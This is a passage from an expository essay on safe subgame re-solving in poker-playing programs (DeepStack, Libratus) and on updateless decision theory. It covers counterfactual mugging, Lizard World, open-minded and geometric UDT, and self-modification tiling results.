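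During play, the program reaches a *subgame*, which usually consists of everything that can follow from the bets and shared cards both players have seen, whatever hidden cards they hold. A subgame is small enough to solve in more detail than the whole game. A chess program can solve the current position and ignore the rest of the game, but doing this in poker can produce a very poor strategy.

### Coin Toss

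*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game to explain the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin, which brings in $0.50 on average if it shows heads and costs $0.50 if it shows tails. The owner can instead play, and a second player then guesses the side. The owner pays $1 if the guess is right and receives $1 if it is wrong.

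If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells on heads and plays on tails, for an average of $0.75. If the guesser always says tails, the owner averages $0.25. The guesser does best by saying heads 25% of the time. Playing is then worth as much as selling, whichever side the coin shows, and the owner averages zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, the guesser would do best by saying heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be unchanged.

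Suppose a program has to guess, and its blueprint is poor. Under the blueprint, the program guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives the owner $1. The blueprint also predicts that the owner plays 3/4 of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When the owner plays, the program can use this prediction to calculate the posterior probability of heads, which is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. Always guessing heads therefore seems best, with an expected gain of $0.20.

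An owner who anticipates this earns $0.75 on average, compared with $0.50 against the blueprint. Replanning has made the program more exploitable. Researchers call this method *unsafe* subgame solving.

This problem does not meet the first condition for the two rules to agree, which is that outcomes depend only on actions the planner actually takes. When the owner sells, the program never guesses, but the owner may have sold because of how the program would have guessed. The unsafe method changes the program's guess and assumes that the owner's earlier choice stays the same.

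Re-solving can produce an exploitable strategy even when the player's beliefs about the opponent are correct. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) illustrate this in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. If the second player correctly believes that the first chose each option with probability 1/3, every reply has an expected value of 0. A solver may therefore return "always rock", which loses every time to an opponent who switches to paper.

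A program can also play badly by combining parts of different good strategies. In a game from Schmid's thesis, one player secretly chooses heads or tails, and then both see a signal, left or right. The other player wins by matching the choice after "left" and by choosing the opposite after "right". Choosing heads after both signals wins half the time against any opponent, and so does choosing tails after both. But a program that solves each case separately may choose heads after "left" and tails after "right", and then it loses every time to an opponent who chose tails.

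### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues gave the first method for re-solving a subgame with a guarantee. It has four steps.

1. For each hand the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, work out the most that the opponent could earn from there against the blueprint. Store these values.
2. Build a modified subgame. It deals hands with probabilities that reflect chance and the program's own earlier actions, but draws no conclusions from what the opponent did.
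3. Let the opponent look at its hand and choose whether to enter the subgame or leave with the stored value.
4. Solve the modified game and play the program's side of the solution.

The extra choice in step 3 is called the *gadget*. In Coin Toss, the stored values are $0 for an owner with heads and $0.50 for an owner with tails. If the program says heads with probability h and tails with probability t, playing is worth 1 − 2h to an owner with heads and 1 − 2t to an owner with tails. These stay within the stored values only if h is at least 1/2 and t is at least 1/4, so the program cannot always say heads.

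The new strategy is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint. The opponent can always leave and take the stored value of their hand, so in the solution each hand is worth at least that much to them. The program could hold every hand to its stored value by playing the blueprint, so the average over hands cannot exceed the average stored value. Each hand is therefore worth exactly its stored value, and entering the subgame cannot be worth more.

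Suppose an opponent plays the best response to the blueprint combined with the new subgame strategy. The program plays as before outside the subgame, and entering the subgame is worth no more to the opponent than before, whatever hand the opponent holds. None of the opponent's options therefore improves at any earlier decision, back to the start of the game, so the best response is worth no more than it was against the blueprint.

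In practice the solutions are approximate. Burch and colleagues prove that re-solving with approximate solutions raises exploitability by at most (N − 1)ε₁ + ε₂. Here N is the number of distinguishable situations at the start of the subgame, ε₁ bounds the error in the original subgame strategy, and ε₂ bounds the error in solving the modified game.

### Getting more than the blueprint

The gadget doesn't require any improvement. In Coin Toss, the blueprint itself is a solution, so the program may go on forfeiting a quarter of the time. The *max-margin* method, published in 2016, instead chooses the new strategy that maximizes

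min over opponent hands of (stored value − new value).

To compute it, the program subtracts the stored values from the payoffs and lets the opponent choose which hand to start with. In Coin Toss, the program guesses heads with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 3/8, which lowers the value of playing by $0.25 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

Brown and Sandholm added two improvements, one of which uses the owner's earlier mistakes. An owner who plays with heads against the blueprint gives up $0.50, because selling was worth $0.50 and playing is worth nothing. They call this difference a *gift*. The program can let the value of playing with heads rise to as much as $0.50 without giving the owner a reason to play, so it can concentrate on tails. If several subgames follow the same mistake, the program has to divide the gift among them, because counting the full gift in each one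 could break the guarantee.

The other improvement replaces the stored values with estimates of what each hand would be worth if the program played the remaining subgames as well as possible. If the estimates are exact, the method recovers the best strategy. Otherwise, the bound on exploitability rises by twice the largest error, provided the program uses max-margin and the game has no private actions. Brown and Sandholm found that a very rough strategy can still give good estimates. In one poker game, a calculation on a simplified version 0.02% of the full game's size estimated one player's expected winnings at 35 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, when the true figure was about 37. An ideal opponent could beat the other player's strategy from the same calculation by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

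Applied to Coin Toss, the methods give these results:

| Method | Says heads | Says tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Resolving gadget | At least 1/2 | At least 1/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | $0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Resolving gadget with exact equilibrium values | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

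### From small poker games to DeepStack and Libratus

Burch and colleagues originally wanted to save memory. A complete strategy for limit hold'em, a simpler form of the game, would have taken over 200 terabytes. They could solve the game in less than 16 gigabytes by storing only the early part of the strategy and the opponent's values, and recomputing the rest when needed, but the computation would have taken too long at the time.

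They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck. Starting from an almost exact equilibrium, they threw away the strategy for every subgame and computed it again. As the solver ran longer, exploitability fell towards zero with the gadget but levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with unsafe re-solving. In a second test, the blueprint came from a simplified game and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The gadget reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the unsafe method ended at 0.39. Against the original blueprint, however, the unsafe strategy won slightly more, by about 0.004 chips per hand, so it is the better choice if the program knows how its opponent plays.

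Schmid reports a comparison of re-solving methods on about 2,000 subgames from the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. The score for each subgame is the smallest improvement across all opponent hands. The average score, in hundredths of a big blind, was 101 for max-margin, 9 for the resolving gadget and −519 for unsafe re-solving.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability directly in shortened versions of hold'em. The blueprints in the table below sorted about 1.3 million situations per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

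| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Gadget with estimates, allowance for their errors, and gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

The unsafe method did well with the two cruder blueprints but made the best one almost ten times as exploitable. A designer who tested it only on crude blueprints would have missed this. The method in the last row has no strict guarantee either, because its estimates can be wrong, but it was the best or close to the best in every column.

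Re-solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include. Earlier programs rounded such bets, treating $101 as $100, for example. In another test game, this rounding was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Solving a new subgame after each unexpected bet reduced this to 119 thousandths.

The program Libratus used these techniques from the third betting round on. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four top specialists and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand.

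DeepStack, another program from the same period, re-solves throughout the game, a method that Schmid, one of its developers, calls continual re-solving. After each decision, the program updates its own probabilities of holding each hand and the opponent's stored values, which become the constraints for the next decision. It looks only a limited way ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. Schmid credits DeepStack as the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, while Brown and Sandholm credit Libratus as the first to beat top players.

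### Choosing among safe strategies

A gadget game can have infinitely many solutions, some better than others in the full game. In Coin Toss, the resolving gadget's solutions range in exploitability from $0.25 to $0.50. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) traces this to hands with which the opponent would choose to leave. The solver gains nothing in the gadget game by playing well against those hands, just as a planner gains no expected value under its prior by choosing one instruction over another at a history it never reaches.

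Their remedy is to make the opponent enter the subgame with every hand with at least a small probability, and to let that minimum shrink towards zero. The relative sizes of the minimums for different hands can come from the blueprint's prediction of the opponent's earlier play. The unsafe method went wrong by relying on these beliefs, but here they are used only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

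They tested this on Leduc hold'em and two other small games, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, with 45 blueprints in each. The refinement did not raise exploitability, and in some cases reduced it by more than half compared with an ordinary solver. Combined with the resolving gadget, it did about as well as unsafe re-solving where that method was strong, while keeping the guarantee.

How much the refinement helps depends on the beliefs. In Coin Toss, it stops the program from forfeiting. But the blueprint's prediction makes heads more likely, so the program guesses heads 3/4 of the time, and its exploitability is still $0.50. If the prediction had made tails more likely, the program would have guessed each side equally often, and its exploitability would have been $0.25.

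That is lower than max-margin's $0.375. Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin is not strictly better than the resolving gadget, although many researchers had thought it was. They note that DeepStack's developers had already found the resolving gadget better in early experiments.

Neither gadget can always fix a bad blueprint. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is "always rock", so an opponent who has chosen scissors loses 1. The new strategy must also make that opponent lose at least 1, and only "always rock" does. Both gadgets require the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every possible hand, which is more than a program needs to lower its exploitability.

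### Learning during play

All these methods need an explicit table of the subgame, which is impossible when there are too many hidden states to list. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead train a neural network further during play. A second network generates possible hidden states that fit what the program has seen, corrected so that they don't depend on assumptions about the opponent's strategy. A small temporary network serves as the gadget, learning when the opponent would enter or leave. A network also estimates the stored values.

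They also studied a form of protection that needs no gadget. It penalizes the program for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, such as the blueprint. If the reference strategy has exploitability ε, the penalty has strength η and no payoff is larger than R, then solving the whole game this way gives an exploitability of at most

ε + R√(4ε/η).

With R = 1, η = 0.2 (the strength used in the experiments) and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.46, so the guarantee is weak unless the blueprint is already excellent. The guarantee also doesn't cover a program that re-solves one subgame and plays the blueprint elsewhere.

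In small games, the learned gadget made weak blueprints much less exploitable, but it made the strongest ones in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly worse. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that the training was too short and that errors in the estimates added noise. In Battleship, programs that learned during play won over 80% of games against opponents that spent the same extra time training on the whole game. Unsafe versions often did better than the gadget in the large games. These results come from matches against particular opponents, and nobody can compute exploitability in games of that size.

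The researchers had to reset the network to the blueprint after each game. Otherwise, what it learned in one subgame changed how it played others and made it worse overall.

### More than two players

The two-player guarantee depends on the program losing whatever the opponent gains. With three players, a new strategy can move money from one opponent to another while the program's result stays the same. The opponent who now loses may have a reason to change strategy, even though the program's check on that opponent shows nothing wrong. Pluribus, a strong program for six-player poker, re-solved subgames without any guarantee.

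Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, offer a check that a program can run after re-solving. They measure the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone, and prove that re-solving raises this by no more than the sum of four terms:

- the value that the blueprint left unclaimed in the subgame
- the error in the new solution
- the amount by which opponents can exceed their stored values
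- the amount by which the players' total payoff can change, which is zero in poker without a house fee

If the sum is above a chosen tolerance, the program keeps the blueprint.

In three-player Leduc, re-solving caused harm beyond a small tolerance in 12% of cases without a gadget and 2% with the standard gadget. In three-player Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, the figures were 80% and 29%. The check rejected every harmful change, but it also rejected many harmless ones, accepting 86% of the standard gadget's changes in Leduc and 41% in Kuhn. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solving.

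### What carries over to a single planner

A planner that faces no real opponent can use the gadget if it plans for the worst case. In the earlier urn example, the best plan in advance was to bet on blue if the ball was not green, but an ordinary replanner switched to red. The planner can treat the unknown share of blue balls as the opponent's hidden hand. If half the balls are blue, the plan wins the bet in 1/2 of all draws, while a bet on red would win in 1/3. Because switching would be worse in that case, the gadget rules it out and the planner still bets on blue.

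Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit this pattern. The rules of poker specify every payoff, so a program can calculate what each hand would have earned in branches that did not occur. It can also assume that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. Omega acts on a prediction and isn't trying to minimize the agent's winnings, so a limit on what Omega could gain doesn't determine whether Omega pays on tails. The planner needs a model of how Omega responds to the policy, and an engineer with that model can calculate offsets directly.

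Poker programs and updateless agents both judge an action partly by its effect on branches that did not occur. Neither Burch and colleagues nor Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, in their two 2026 papers, draw this structural parallel. They present re-solving as a way to resist an opponent whose earlier choices the program cannot know.

The two cases also differ in how much the agent expects, given its posterior, to lose by keeping to the policy. If the owner in Coin Toss follows an equilibrium strategy and plays, heads and tails are equally likely, so either guess has the same expected payoff. The program can then guess heads 25% of the time without lowering its expected payoff. It expects to lose something only if it trusts a prediction that the owner departs from equilibrium. An agent that pays Omega, however, is certain that it is losing $100. The success of poker programs shows that a replanner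 can protect a strategy chosen in advance with a reasonable amount of computation, but someone can accept this and still think the agent should refuse to pay Omega.

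## Choosing the prior and the moment from which to optimize

An updateless agent pays Omega only because its prior gives tails a high enough probability. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore only as good as the prior, so the designer of an updateless planner has to decide which beliefs to start from, when to fix them, and what may still change them.

### The same coin every week

A variant in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how much depends on these decisions. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) The coin lands heads, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is still using last week's toss. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay.

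Under the prior, paying in any given week adds the same 4,950 to the value of a policy as in the single mugging, whatever the policy does in other weeks. The best policy is therefore to pay every week. (Demski assumes that utility is linear in money and discounts later weeks, so that the total stays finite.)

Without discounting, this policy has an expected value of $495,000 over 100 weeks. The expected value would be the same if Omega tossed a fresh coin each week, but the agent would then lose money only if all 100 tosses landed heads. With a single toss, the agent has an even chance of paying $10,000 and getting nothing.

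People who accept the first payment on ex ante grounds can accept the hundredth on the same grounds, since the agent already knew the coin had landed heads when it first paid. Others think the case refutes that reasoning. Demski expects many readers to lose confidence as the weeks go by, because tails feels like a real possibility at first and an imaginary one after two years. The doubt grows if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, since the digit could never have been different.

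Fading confidence is weak evidence by itself, because if being a sure loss makes the hundredth payment foolish, it made the first one foolish too. Demski's main concern, though, is that an agent that never updates may be unable to learn.

### How a broad prior can block learning

A puzzle specifies the prior, but a real planner has to discover what situation it is in, so it needs a prior broad enough to cover many possible worlds. A planner following the updateless rule keeps taking all of those worlds into account, whatever it observes. The usual claim that an updateless agent pays Omega assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the choice.

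Demski illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is updateful. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World and Earth equal chances, and the lizards' reward is worth L dollars. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth ½ × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × $L. If L is more than 4,950, the agent refuses Omega, even after years of evidence that it lives on Earth.

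Making Lizard World improbable helps only if its rewards are limited. At a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to change the policy. A very broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which covers every computable world, includes many such worlds.

One remedy is to delay updating. In a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t acts updatelessly on the beliefs supported by its evidence up to an earlier time f(t), which grows without limit. Suppose the delay is ten weeks. If Omega keeps using a toss from the first week, the agent pays ten times, a total of $1,000, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the beliefs it acts on never include the latest toss.

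This gives up dynamic consistency. At the start, the agent would judge that paying in week 11 is worth 4,950, so it would want to bind itself to pay. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that this kind of learning makes it ignore that reason.

Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose engineers want an AI system to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They would want the system to find out which is correct and then use it, rather than trade off the two forever. People are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a persuasive case for updating on evidence about which prior to use, but it doesn't show that a coin toss should count as such evidence.

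The alternative is to keep the updateless rule and choose a prior in which no world can give unlimited rewards for behaviour in other worlds. Demski compares this to the common assumption in learning theory that exploration is never fatal. It makes the mathematics tractable, but Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World.

### Which moment counts as the start

The builder also has to choose the moment from which to optimize. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes the moment when the first physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure comes into existence. For an AI system, this thing is the original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on paper. Going back further would make little sense, because the agent has no control over the researcher who wrote the code or over the initial state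 of the universe, even if the universe is deterministic and one could in principle work out the agent's policy from that state.

When the agent scores policies, it ignores what it has observed about events after the code came into existence but keeps the rest of its knowledge. It therefore pays Omega if the coin landed after that date and refuses if the coin landed before it.

Meacham's cohesive rule optimizes from much further back, using the beliefs an agent should have with no evidence at all. Barnett, following the philosopher Preston Greene, objects that in cases such as Newcomb's problem an agent should reason from an earlier time rather than from a state of ignorance. On this view, an engineer who already knows a great deal about the world can put that knowledge into the prior.

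The prior also has to describe how offers come about. A swindler could toss a coin until it lands heads and only then ask for money. Barnett points out that this is a different decision problem, in which an agent following the policy-based rule refuses to pay.

The moment from which an agent optimizes affects which other agents its policy controls. Suppose two students build agents that face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. If both students copied one algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the policy is what the professor wrote, and it determines how both agents behave. If the professor wrote only "use your favourite decision theory" and the students happened to choose the same one, each agent's policy originates with the student who built it. On Barnett's account, the right choice can differ between the two cases even though the finished programs are identical.

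Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging, and relies on Parfit's hitchhiker to show the value of ignoring later observations. This gives limited support because the hitchhiker gains in the actual world by paying. Fixing the date from which to optimize also doesn't settle the weekly mugging, because the agent pays forever if the toss came after its code was written.

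### Possibilities that the prior left out

A planner may also meet a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two responses. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the best policy under that prior.

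Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing hers. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare whatever it does, so her best policy is always to dare.

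Now suppose there is also a "crazy" type of predictor that always dares, and its prior probability is p. Always daring is worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1. Alice should therefore be ready to swerve if p is above 1/10.

If Alice has never thought of the crazy type, she expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, she thinks of the crazy type. If she then decides she should have given the two types equal probability from the beginning, daring has an ex ante value of −5, so she swerves.

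This differs from Bayesian updating, because Alice does not count the predictor's move as evidence about its type. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, she values always daring at −0.5 ex ante, so she dares and crashes. An updateful planner would swerve regardless of p, because the predictor has already dared.

Open-mindedness creates an opening for a normal predictor, which can dare deliberately so that Alice thinks of the crazy type and swerves. Macé and colleagues therefore consider a third kind of agent, which revises its plan only if doing so would not make it exploitable. With p = 1/2, the three do as follows:

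| Agent | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded unless exploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

No rule can always be both ex ante optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer optimality, which is sensible here because avoiding a loss of 1 to one type of opponent means crashing with the other.

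Their proposal doesn't specify how to set the revised prior. One idea, reverse Bayesianism, is to preserve the ratios between the old probabilities. If two hypotheses had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and a newly discovered one gets 0.2, the old ones become 0.6 and 0.2. But this rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get, and critics point out that discovering it may be a reason to change the old ratio too.

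An open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: replanning may take too much computation, the agent may expect to come to hold beliefs it does not now endorse, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to simulate. The last reason also appears in ordinary planning. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows in a model of damaged plans that when replanning uses no resources, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it.

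LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry edited in May 2026, defines open-minded updatelessness as any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating. These approaches can lead to different choices. In the weekly mugging, an agent that updates late stops paying, while an agent that revises its prior only for new possibilities or principles keeps paying because it knew from the start that the coin could land heads.

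### Treating hypotheses as parties to a bargain

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses Hᵢ and treats them like parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the planner follows an updateful policy π_b. Otherwise it chooses

argmax over π of ∏ [E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π_b)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses. Each factor is the gain over the updateful policy if that hypothesis is true. A variant raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so that the result depends less on how one divides the prior.

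The motivating problem is an AI system that has to learn what people value. They are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. The system can achieve a value of 100 by making rainbows if people value rainbows, or 90 by making puppies if they value puppies. The expected value is 95 if the system learns which they value and acts accordingly, compared with 50 if it always makes rainbows, so an updateless system learns.

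But under each hypothesis, what the system would have done in the other possible universe might also matter. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The updateless system therefore makes rainbows whatever it learns about people, and if they value puppies, it achieves nothing.

The product rule never allows this, because always making rainbows scores lower under the puppy hypothesis than the updateful policy does. With Demski's numbers, no policy improves on the updateful one under both hypotheses, so there are no gains to bargain over. Suppose instead that the system can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90 in the universe where people value rainbows, and rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 45 in the other universe.

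| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Prior average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (updateful) | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Make the opposite in each universe | 200 | 90 | 145 | 100 × 45 = 4,500 |
| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | 200 × (−45) = −9,000 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | (−100) × 90 = −9,000 |

The ordinary updateless rule selects rainbows everywhere. Geometric UDT selects the exchange, which is better than the updateful policy under both hypotheses. An ordinary updateless planner would make the same choice if it assigned rainbows a prior probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5. Demski likewise describes Geometric UDT as replacing the planner's honest prior with a fair one.

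The planner has to restrict the formula to policies that make no hypothesis worse off because, as a reader of the post pointed out, two losses can multiply to a large positive number. For example, a policy of making nothing has gains of −100 and −45, and their product is also 4,500.

Directly opposed hypotheses cause a deeper failure. Suppose the prior also includes one hypothesis under which a bell should ring and another, equally strong, under which it should stay silent. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so every permitted policy gives both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero, so the planner is indifferent between the valuable exchange and the updateful policy. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the updateful one under all of them. Demski thinks this will be common with machine learning, and suggests looking for improvements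 within a large enough coalition of hypotheses instead of across all of them.

Another reader argues that always making rainbows is correct if both hypotheses are nosy and equally likely. Demski replies that this is true if the even odds represent what people care about, but not if they represent ignorance of people's true values. In that case, the exchange is sure to beat the updateful policy when judged by the true values, whichever they are. It isn't sure to beat always making rainbows, which does better than the exchange by 100 if rainbows are right and worse by 90 if they are not.

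The division into hypotheses can also affect the planner's choice. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under one and gains $10,000 under the other, so the planner refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950, so the planner pays. In the symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 on either side, paying gains $9,900 on both, so the planner pays under either division. When heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the rule fits the view that an agent should pay in the symmetric case but not in the original.

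A payment that is a pure loss on heads could still be part of a larger bargain. Demski suggested in an earlier essay that an agent might then pay in some weeks and not others. Suppose other parts of the bargain leave the agent $2,000 better off on heads. If it pays Omega in n of the weeks, the product of the gains on heads and tails is (2,000 − 100n) × 10,000n, which is highest at ten weeks.

### Committing too early

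Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that any rule of this kind can solve the problem in general. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, he argues that a planner that fixes its policy early has learned too little to choose well, but one that waits may already have learned things it would have been better off not acting on. He adds that a planner can find the right moment only if it has thought long enough to have updated already, or if its prior happens to be good.

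Early commitment is most dangerous when several planners do it at once. Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems may rush to commit before thinking carefully, because in Chicken the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. Suppose two planners each assign a 0.95 probability to the other swerving. Each expects −0.5 from daring and −1 from swerving, so both commit to daring and get −10.

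Defenders of the updateless rule reply that an updateless planner never has a reason to avoid information unless somebody punishes it for knowing. For such a planner, learning means responding to news as its earlier self would have wanted. It can learn a digit of π, use it to win a quiz, and still pay Omega as if it did not know the digit.

Critics accept this but point out that the planner still has to decide in advance which actions may depend on which information. A planner that swerves whenever the other driver has committed avoids crashes but gives the other driver a reason to commit. One that always drives straight deters some opponents but crashes into others. The choice depends on the planner's early beliefs about its opponents, and two planners with different beliefs can still collide. The defenders have therefore shown that information does no harm by the standard of the planner's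 own prior, but not that the prior is a good enough guide to such decisions.

A compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such a planner pays Omega after a coin toss but refuses once it has worked out the relevant digit of π. Its rule gives it no incentive to stop thinking, so it has less reason to rush into a commitment. But it will sometimes wish it had committed before doing the calculation. The line between calculation and observation is also hard to draw, since a planner can work out a digit itself or read it in a table.

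### Uncertainty about mathematics

A planner that hasn't yet thought has poor beliefs about mathematics, including the consequences of its own policies, but thinking is in effect a way of updating. abramdemski proposed a compromise based on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the way a market sets prices, with programs as the traders. If the planner has n steps of computation, it runs the market for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses those early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy then specifies how to use the results of the full n steps.

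Suppose n is a million and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 20. If Omega's digit takes 1,000 steps to compute, the planner chooses its policy before it knows the digit, so paying looks best if its early beliefs are sensible. It would already know a digit that takes only ten steps, and would refuse to pay. With a slower-growing f, the planner would choose its policy before it knew even some of the easier digits, but it would have to rely on cruder beliefs. The post offers no principled way to set f.

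The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an agent use even earlier beliefs to decide how to choose using its early beliefs. Soto answered that each added level gives more protection against acting on unwanted knowledge, but also makes the agent decide more when it has barely begun to think.

At least one problem seems to persist for any f that keeps growing. A planner gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but a troll destroys the bridge if the planner crosses only as a random experiment. Suppose the planner could prove that crossing is worth 0. It would then cross only as a random experiment, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing really would be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. The planner therefore proves that crossing is worth 0 and stays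 put. abramdemski gives only a sketch of this proof.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the starting beliefs of such a reasoner "terrible". They want it to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, and they use an example to show how an updateless planner can do so. The agent first sees some practice tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value equally likely. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

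In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The best policy is to pay if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. The agent therefore pays after eight heads in eight tosses, when the estimate is 9/10, but refuses after ten heads in ten tosses, when it is 11/12.

In another version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every set of practice tosses it might have seen. Instructing the agent to pay after a particular set adds 50 times that set's prior probability to the expected reward, and at most 10 times that probability to the expected cost. The best policy is therefore to always pay, whatever the practice tosses show, so the updateless agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega does.

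Demski and colleagues have not found a way to get the same behaviour from a planner that is uncertain about mathematics. One obstacle is defining what such a planner observes when it thinks. If the observation is its complete list of current beliefs, a statement describing that list is far larger than any statement the planner has yet assigned a probability to. They outline a modified form of logical induction that deals with the size problem but leave the rest as conjecture.

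### When an agent would keep its own rule

The argument that updating gives an agent an incentive to change itself is persuasive only if updateless agents lack that incentive. In 2024 Demski could still answer that nobody had proved they do. *Understanding Trust* gives the first proofs, which it describes as mathematical sketches. In the paper, a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to modify it.

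The simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The result assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces, not on how the agent arrives at that behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

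Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 principle that such results should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do. They therefore turn to UDT1, which chooses one action at a time.

UDT1 can fail in cases like the $10 or $20 problem, which would give it a reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies. The second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action at the same history. The result follows easily, but the agent trusts itself mainly because the theorem assumes that its choices are good.

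A third theorem lets the agent reason about its own procedure. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes one instruction and cannot force further modifications.
- Changing an instruction has the same value as already having the new one.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1, without knowing which actions this will produce.
- The best action at one history stays best when the agent also makes its best choice at another.
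- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best one available.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent also needs reliable probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known framework for these is computationally infeasible.

All three theorems use the agent's initial prior to evaluate every modification. An agent with Lizard World in its prior can satisfy the first theorem and still refuse Omega forever, without wanting to change.
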